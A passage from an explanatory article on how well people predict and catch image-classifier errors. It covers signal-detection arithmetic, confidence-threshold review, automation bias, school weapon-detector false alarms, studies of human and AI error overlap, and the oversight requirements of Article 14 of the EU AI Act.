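With a pair, the person picks the photograph with the higher x. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

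P(correct choice) = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the 81.4% that Meding and colleagues measured, d′/√2 is 0.893 and d′ is 1.26.

With a single photograph, the person also needs a threshold, c, and expects a failure only if x is above it:

share of errors foreseen = Φ(d′ − c),

share of correct answers doubted = Φ(−c).

The formula for pairs does not include a person's threshold for predicting an error. Someone who thinks classifiers almost never fail can still choose well between two pictures when told that the classifier failed on one of them. Shown the same pictures one at a time, that person may expect the classifier to get nearly all of them right. A forced choice can also draw on faint impressions. In its account of the experiments with subtly altered pictures, Google DeepMind (2024) notes that people use perceptual signals too weak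 for them to feel confident about or even be aware of.

People who choose between two wrong labels don't need a threshold either, because they already know that the classifier has failed. But this task only tests whether they can tell which mistake it made. A person might know that a classifier would call an umbrella a broom if it failed, without knowing whether it will fail. In the Rutgers experiments, one option was the true label and the other was wrong, so participants had to judge both whether the classifier had failed and whether the wrong label was plausible.

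We can apply the formulas to those experiments by counting each choice of the wrong label as a prediction of failure. Folke's typical participant foresaw 25.7% of the natural adversarial errors and wrongly expected an error on 2.7% of the correct answers. This gives

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.257) − Φ⁻¹(0.027) = −0.65 + 1.93 = 1.27,

which is almost exactly the sensitivity of Meding's observers. The threshold was 1.93, three times the neutral value of d′/2. So people who did much worse than chance on the errors could, in principle, have been right on about 82% of pairs.

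The close match is partly luck. In the 2022 experiment, people foresaw 33% of the errors and doubted 14% of the correct answers, which gives a sensitivity of only 0.64, or about 67% correct on pairs. Some of this sensitivity may come from the labels shown, since a plausible wrong label next to the picture could itself raise suspicion. Even so, people in both experiments could partly tell errors from correct answers, but a high threshold for expecting an error hid much of that ability. On this account, belief projection mainly raises the threshold, so a picture of a squirrel must look very odd before people expect an error.

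People can be quite willing to predict errors and still often choose the wrong pictures, so a high threshold does not explain every failure. In the baseball test by Glasgow and colleagues, people at first predicted only about 12 of 20 answers correctly, fewer than the 14 they would have scored by always expecting the classifier to be right. If they foresaw three of the six errors, they must have doubted about five of the 14 correct answers, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.37. With a sensitivity of 1.26 and a neutral threshold, they would have scored 14.7.

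Participants in the same study may have noticed more than they could use. They could comment on each picture before they learned the classifier's answer, and they commented on 70% of the pictures it had wrongly labeled as baseball, compared with 53% to 61% of the others. Something about the first group seems to have struck them as worth explaining.

There is little evidence that practice helps people turn such impressions into better predictions. Glasgow's participants got feedback after every picture, but those who saw only the photographs improved little. In an earlier study by the same research group, people did not learn to predict a classifier's performance at all. Zhou and Firestone found that people became better at matching labels to static images over eight trials. However, the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout and participants received no feedback, so they may have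 improved just by ruling out images they had already used.

### Why most warnings would be false

In practice, a classifier may be wrong on far fewer pictures than in these experiments. Suppose a person has the sensitivity of Meding's observers, 1.26, and a neutral threshold of 0.63. That person will flag 73.6% of the classifier's errors as likely failures, but also 26.4% of its correct answers. The table shows what happens with 10,000 photographs at different error rates.

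| Classifier's error rate | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,208 of 3,000 | 1,848 of 7,000 | 54% |
| 10% | 736 of 1,000 | 2,376 of 9,000 | 24% |
| 1% | 74 of 100 | 2,613 of 9,900 | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 2,637 of 9,990 | 0.3% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. At an error rate of 1%, fewer than three flags in 100 are real errors, because the classifier gives 99 correct answers for every wrong one. If Meding's best observer, who was right on 89% of the pairs, did the flagging, about four in 100 flags would be real errors. A person with a neutral threshold would have to be right on about 1,999 of every 2,000 pairs for half of the flags to be real errors.

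A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more errors. If the person flags only 1% of the correct answers, about one flag in eight is a real error, but 86 of the 100 errors go unflagged. The threshold that gives the most correct predictions overall is

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′,

where p is the error rate. At p = 1%, c is 4.27, and the person flags fewer than one error in 700. Someone who wants to predict as many answers as possible should therefore almost never predict a failure, even with an accuracy of four in five on pairs. An overseer who behaves this way isn't necessarily projecting. The evidence from one picture is usually too weak to outweigh the knowledge that errors are rare.

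People could still use the flags to decide which pictures to check. At a 1% error rate and a neutral threshold, the flagged pictures make up 27% of the total and contain 74% of the errors. Checking them would find nearly three times as many errors as checking the same number of pictures chosen at random.

These figures are probably optimistic. Meding's pairs contained only extreme cases, pictures that all the networks got right or all got wrong. On average, the 13 networks were wrong on about 31% of the pictures, and the pictures they all got wrong account for a little under half of those errors. The rest were on pictures that at least one network got right, which people would presumably find harder to pick out. The table's figures also depend on people staying equally alert however rare the errors are, and professional inspectors often don't.

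The same arithmetic applies to the last experiment by Nartker and colleagues, which showed the photographs one at a time in a stream. This format is closer to real supervision, and they suggest that the skill could be useful to teams of people and machines. But a person with a sensitivity of 1.26 and a neutral threshold will be right about 74% of the time when predicting an error if half the pictures fool the machine, and less than 3% of the time if only 1% do.

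### How to test this explanation

Testing whether the threshold explains the conflicting results would require the same people to do both tasks with the same photographs. Half would be natural adversarial images, and half would be correctly classified pictures of the same classes. The two sets should preferably come from the same websites and have equally cluttered backgrounds, so that people could not succeed just by recognising which collection a picture came from. In one session, participants would see pairs of pictures and choose the one the classifier got wrong. In another, they would see the pictures one at a time and rate how likely the classifier was to fail, with a bonus for accuracy.

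The researchers could use the ratings to compare many thresholds, first counting only the highest rating as a flag, then the two highest, and so on. For each threshold, they would plot the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged. The area under the curve is the probability that a random error gets a higher rating than a random correct answer, counting ties as half. If people have the same information in both tasks, this area should equal their accuracy on pairs, even if their impressions don't follow bell curves. If the area is much smaller than that accuracy, people judge single pictures less well than pairs, and the threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

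The experimenters could also vary what participants know about the error rate. One group would be told that the classifier is wrong on half of the pictures, another that it is wrong on 1%, and a third would be told nothing. If belief projection mainly affects people's threshold for flagging a picture, the first group should flag far more pictures than the second, but the area under the curve should be about the same for both. This would also show how much a warning helps without a saliency map. Testing a true error rate of 1% would take many participants, since each would see only about ten errors in 1,000 photographs.

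Recording the classifier's confidence in each answer would be just as important for supervision. People help most when they suspect errors that an automatic confidence check would miss, such as the squirrel labelled "sea lion" at 99%. They add little to that check if they mostly suspect pictures the classifier is already unsure about. We cannot tell from Meding's pairs which kind people suspect, because the researchers chose the pictures by whether the networks were wrong, regardless of the networks' confidence.

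## What a human reviewer catches and misses when a classifier is in use

Predicting a classifier's errors is hard, but many reviewers only have to look at a picture and the classifier's answer and decide whether the answer is right. How many errors they catch depends first on which answers they see.

### Three places to put a person

Suppose a nature reserve uses a classifier to sort its photographs, and one of them is the fox squirrel that ResNet-50 labelled "sea lion" with 99% confidence. The reserve could involve a person in three ways.

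Under advance approval, someone decides before the classifier is used which kinds of picture it may handle alone. That person might well approve clear daylight photographs of common mammals, and the squirrel would go through unchecked. To stop it, they would have had to foresee the error, and the typical participant in the experiment by Folke and colleagues foresaw only about 26% of such errors. Test results help with the overall decision but not with this picture, because they may show that the classifier gets 98% of daylight mammals right without showing what the other 2% have in common.

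A classifier can also test well while relying on a bad rule. *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* (McDonough, 2024) describes an early program for detecting pneumonia that seemed to work well. Its training images came from an emergency department and an outpatient clinic. Researchers later found that it was responding to the type of marker that emergency department technicians used to label the left side of an image. The marker was a useful cue because patients there were more likely to have pneumonia. Nobody approving the program on its accuracy alone would have suspected that it relied on the marker.

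In selective prediction, a person reviews the uncertain cases, deciding every one where the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, no one checks the squirrel photograph, because the classifier's confidence is above that, and the reserve records the animal as a sea lion.

Under full review, a person sees every picture with the classifier's answer beside it. The reviewer can easily see the error without knowing how the classifier works or why it answered "sea lion". McDonough gives another example, a giant office chair outside a furniture shop, which three vision models labeled a guillotine, a turnstile and a forklift. Few people would accept any of those answers.

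### Errors that never reach anyone

An invented example shows how much the choice between these arrangements matters. A classifier labels one million images and gets 50,000 (5%) wrong. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. It gives 800,000 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 1% of those are wrong. Of those 800,000 answers, 600,000 have at least 99% confidence, and 0.2% of the 600,000 are wrong.

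| Answers a person reviews | Images to review | Errors among them | Errors nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% confidence | 200,000 | 42,000 | 8,000 |
| Below 99% confidence | 400,000 | 48,800 | 1,200 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The 90% threshold is efficient because reviewers see 84% of the errors by looking at a fifth of the images. But the other 8,000 errors never reach them, however careful they are. Raising the threshold to 99% doubles their work and still leaves 1,200 errors unreviewed, including the squirrel.

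These figures hold only if the classifier is well calibrated. If 3% of the answers above 90% confidence were wrong and the overall error rate stayed at 5%, reviewers would never see 24,000 errors, nearly half of the total. They might not notice, because they would still receive 200,000 images with plenty of errors among them. The reserve could find out by having someone check a random 10,000 of the answers above 90% confidence. The checker should find about 100 errors if the scores are calibrated and about 300 if 3% of the answers are wrong. This check would measure the problem with little work, but it would leave almost all of the individual errors uncorrected.

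Full review looks like the obvious choice from the table, but the table assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. Let U be the number of errors that nobody sees, S the number that reviewers see, and r the share of those that they correct. The number of errors left at the end is

U + (1 − r) · S.

Reviewers who see only the uncertain cases and correct 95% of the errors in them leave 10,100 errors, including 8,000 in images they never see. If they look at every image, five times as many, and the extra work lowers their success rate to 80%, they leave 10,000 errors, only 100 fewer.

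### Why reviewers miss plain errors

The amount of work is the simplest reason to expect a lower success rate. At four seconds per image, reviewing all million images takes about 1,110 hours, compared with 220 hours for only the answers below 90% confidence. Radiologists face similar time pressure. McDonough cites a study which found that they would have to interpret an image every three to four seconds to keep up with their workload.

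Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 online participants to supervise a classifier under much greater time pressure. The classifier sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 pictures with their labels for 18 seconds, and participants could change a label to "cat", "dog" or "other". Five labels in every round were wrong, and yellow borders marked all five as low-confidence. The ten correct labels had green borders. Participants began with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

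Half of the participants saw only pictures of cats and dogs, and they corrected 4.57 of the five errors on average. The other half also saw small mammals such as squirrels, which the classifier could only label as cats or dogs, and they corrected 4.25. The second group worked slightly faster, and Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the classifier correctly marked all its errors on the unfamiliar animals. They add that the difference between the groups is small and could be due to chance.

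People left between 9% and 15% of the errors uncorrected even though a coloured border marked each one. Much of this must be because they had only about a second per picture. But the task was very favourable in other ways, since a third of the answers were wrong and the classifier wasn't confident in any of the wrong ones. Many participants checked the green pictures anyway, and one complained that this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". They would have been right to check if the classifier made natural adversarial errors. Harris and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments by their group, in which people did worst when the classifier was often wrong but highly confident.

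Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer when their own examination of the evidence would have led them to a different one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

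Mammograms are ambiguous enough that a suggested grade can change a reviewer's judgment. But the label "sea lion" on a clear photograph of a squirrel would probably not convince anyone that the animal was a sea lion.

With natural adversarial images, deference to the classifier probably leads to errors before the reviewer has looked closely at the picture. After seeing hundreds of correct labels in a row, a reviewer may approve the next one with barely a glance at the image.

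Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A wrong label beside a clear photograph is easier to notice than an object hidden in clutter, so these figures may not carry over to full review, but the tendency to miss rare items is still a concern. In the example with a million images, 21% of the answers below 90% confidence are wrong, which should keep reviewers alert. Among the answers with at least 99% confidence, which include the squirrel, only one in 500 is wrong.

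People can look straight at something odd and not notice it. McDonough describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked radiologists to count cancerous nodules in lung scans. The researchers had pasted a gorilla, about 48 times larger than a nodule, into the last set of scans, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. They were looking for nodules, and eye tracking showed that they missed the gorilla even when their eyes had landed on it. A reviewer told to remove blurred photographs or count animals may likewise miss a label that would seem ridiculous to anyone asked to check it.

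An organisation can measure this loss of attention by mixing in deliberately mislabelled pictures. The share that reviewers correct is an estimate of r. Adding these pictures also makes errors less rare.

### Weapon detectors in schools

Some American schools use software that scans security-camera video for guns. When it flags a possible gun, people check the images before anyone calls the police. These reviewers see only the frames that the software flagged, so they can stop a false alarm but cannot notice a gun that the software missed.

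Two well-documented false alarms happened in late 2025. The first was on October 20 outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where 16-year-old Taki Allen had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. The school's system, made by Omnilert, mistakenly flagged a gun. The table combines the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with reports by The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper.

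| Who | What they saw | What they decided | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff, by 7:04 p.m. | An image from the camera | It closely resembled a gun | The image, a short video and the camera's location, to the school district |
| Two district safety officials and a police representative, 7:05–7:06 | The alert | No weapon, so they cancelled it | A cancellation notice |
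| The principal, by 7:17 | The alert's video, paused and enlarged, but not the cancellation | A possible threat | A report to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| Police, from 7:23 | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | To detain the students | – |

Officers arrived with guns drawn, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. They handcuffed and searched Allen and found only the crisp packet.

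The review caught the mistake within about two minutes, but the communication afterwards failed. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert and that anyone enlarging the image on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same software, alerts go only to the security team. The district's director of school safety said that principals "are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives.

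It is less clear that the image was a natural adversarial one. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it, and its spokesperson said that the object still looked like a gun to most people. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, with an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. Omnilert has not published the image, citing privacy. The company's reviewers agreed with the software but the district's did not, so the picture was probably ambiguous, at least at first glance. The company's reviewers also knew that the software had raised an alarm, which may have swayed them. Showing the same image to people who had not been told about the alert would help test this.

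In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege in their complaint that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*) and that officials introduced the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). No court has ruled on these claims.

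The inspector general's figures, which Matthews also gives, show that these reviewers rarely see a real threat. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would lead to a call. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

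The laboratory results suggest that reviewers will dismiss real guns when threats are this rare. But reviewers also know that missing a gun could lead to deaths, which pushes them towards confirming anything doubtful. The first review filters out 96% of the flags, so it removes a great many false alarms, but this figure doesn't show how many real guns, if any, reviewers have dismissed.

The second false alarm came on December 9, 2025, at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes software flagged a student carrying a clarinet. Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into lockdown. The boy's pose and clothes may explain why the reviewers agreed with the software. He was holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle" and wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day, according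 to the police report that the television station WKMG obtained for News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025).

ZeroEyes sends images of a suspected gun to its headquarters, where a person decides whether the weapon is real. In this case, the reviewer forwarded the alert. While officers were on their way, someone looked at the school's camera footage again, and the dispatcher told them the object was probably an instrument. A second look corrected the first reviewer's mistake, as it had in Baltimore County, but this time the police were already responding. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended.

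The costume and the pose would mislead a person as well as a classifier, so the clarinet is not a good example of a natural adversarial image either. Someone at the school who knew about the dress-up day could have interpreted the picture much more easily than a stranger at the company's headquarters. Reviewers are also expected to decide quickly. At VOLT, a similar company, they watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, and VOLT's chief executive said the aim was to let them make a "quick, split-second decision without making mistakes" (Education Week, 2025).

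Reviewers who see only the software's alerts cannot catch what it fails to flag. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, Matthews reports, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun before the shooting. The courts have not established this. If it is true, the company's reviewers had no alert to check, just as a reviewer checking only "squirrel" alerts would not see the squirrel that a classifier confidently labelled "sea lion".

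### When people and classifiers make different mistakes

Review works best when the person is usually right about the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(classifier wrong) · P(person wrong | classifier wrong).

For natural adversarial images, the last factor is small by definition. How small it is for ordinary errors depends on the task.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared online workers' labels with those of 13 classifiers trained on such labels. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The people were right 82% to 83% of the time and the classifiers 84% to 90%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other, and these differed from the people's mistakes. This held even when the researchers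 trained the classifiers on different people's labels or gave them different network designs.

They then calculated how often at least one member of a pair was right.

| Partner for a classifier that is right 84.96% of the time | Partner's own accuracy | At least one of the two right |
|---|---|---|
| Another classifier | 89.95% | 92.34% |
| One person | 81.88% | 95.82% |
| Majority vote of three people | 90.97% | 97.13% |

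The person was right on 72% of the pictures the classifier got wrong. The second classifier was right on only 49% of them, although it was more accurate than the person overall. If the two classifiers' errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 1.5% of all the pictures, but both were wrong on 7.7%. For the classifier and the person, the expected figure was 2.7% and the actual figure was 4.2%.

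The last column of the table is an upper limit, because reaching it would require knowing whether to believe the person or the classifier. Liu and colleagues also tried a practical rule that replaces the classifier's answer with the person's whenever the classifier's confidence is below about 60%. It raised accuracy, and adding a person helped more than adding the best available classifier. People's accuracy barely depended on the classifier's confidence, so they were more accurate than the classifiers on low-confidence pictures.

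This is good evidence for reviewing uncertain cases on everyday pictures, but the rule doesn't correct confident errors. The classifier's 99% answer stands even when the person has labelled the picture correctly. A better rule would be based on disagreement between the person and the classifier. In full review, the reviewer could label each picture before seeing the classifier's answer, and a second person could settle the differences. This would also protect against automation bias, but it would take even more work.

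The best evidence from real use comes from breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

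The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. Cancers that came to light between screenings were only 12% less common, and that difference could be due to chance. The missed share can fall further because it also drops when screening finds additional cancers, including some that would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment. The software determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a person still saw the images it confidently got wrong.

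Human review helps much less when people and classifiers find the same pictures hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained networks of five designs to diagnose skin conditions from magnified photographs. They picked 190 pictures that all five had misdiagnosed and 80 that all five had diagnosed correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed all 270 without knowing which ones the networks had got wrong.

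Cino and colleagues measured agreement with the recorded diagnosis by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The dermatologists' kappa was 0.61 on the pictures that the networks got right and only 0.08 on those they got wrong. If chance alone produced 20% agreement, these values would mean agreeing with the recorded diagnosis on about 69% and 26% of the pictures. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult pictures. A similar measure for groups fell from 0.456 to 0.275.

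The paper names poor image quality as a primary cause, but blur or low quality gave the dermatologists trouble in only 18 of the 270 pictures. Even if all 18 were among the difficult ones, they would be less than a tenth of that group. Many of the other pictures may not show enough to settle the diagnosis. Some of the recorded diagnoses may also be wrong, as some of ImageNet-A's labels are. Whatever the cause, a dermatologist reviewing these answers would seldom have corrected them. A second look at the same photograph is of little use in such cases, and the patient needs a better photograph or a biopsy.

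### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act originally set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amendment that moves the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the high-risk areas the Act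 lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.
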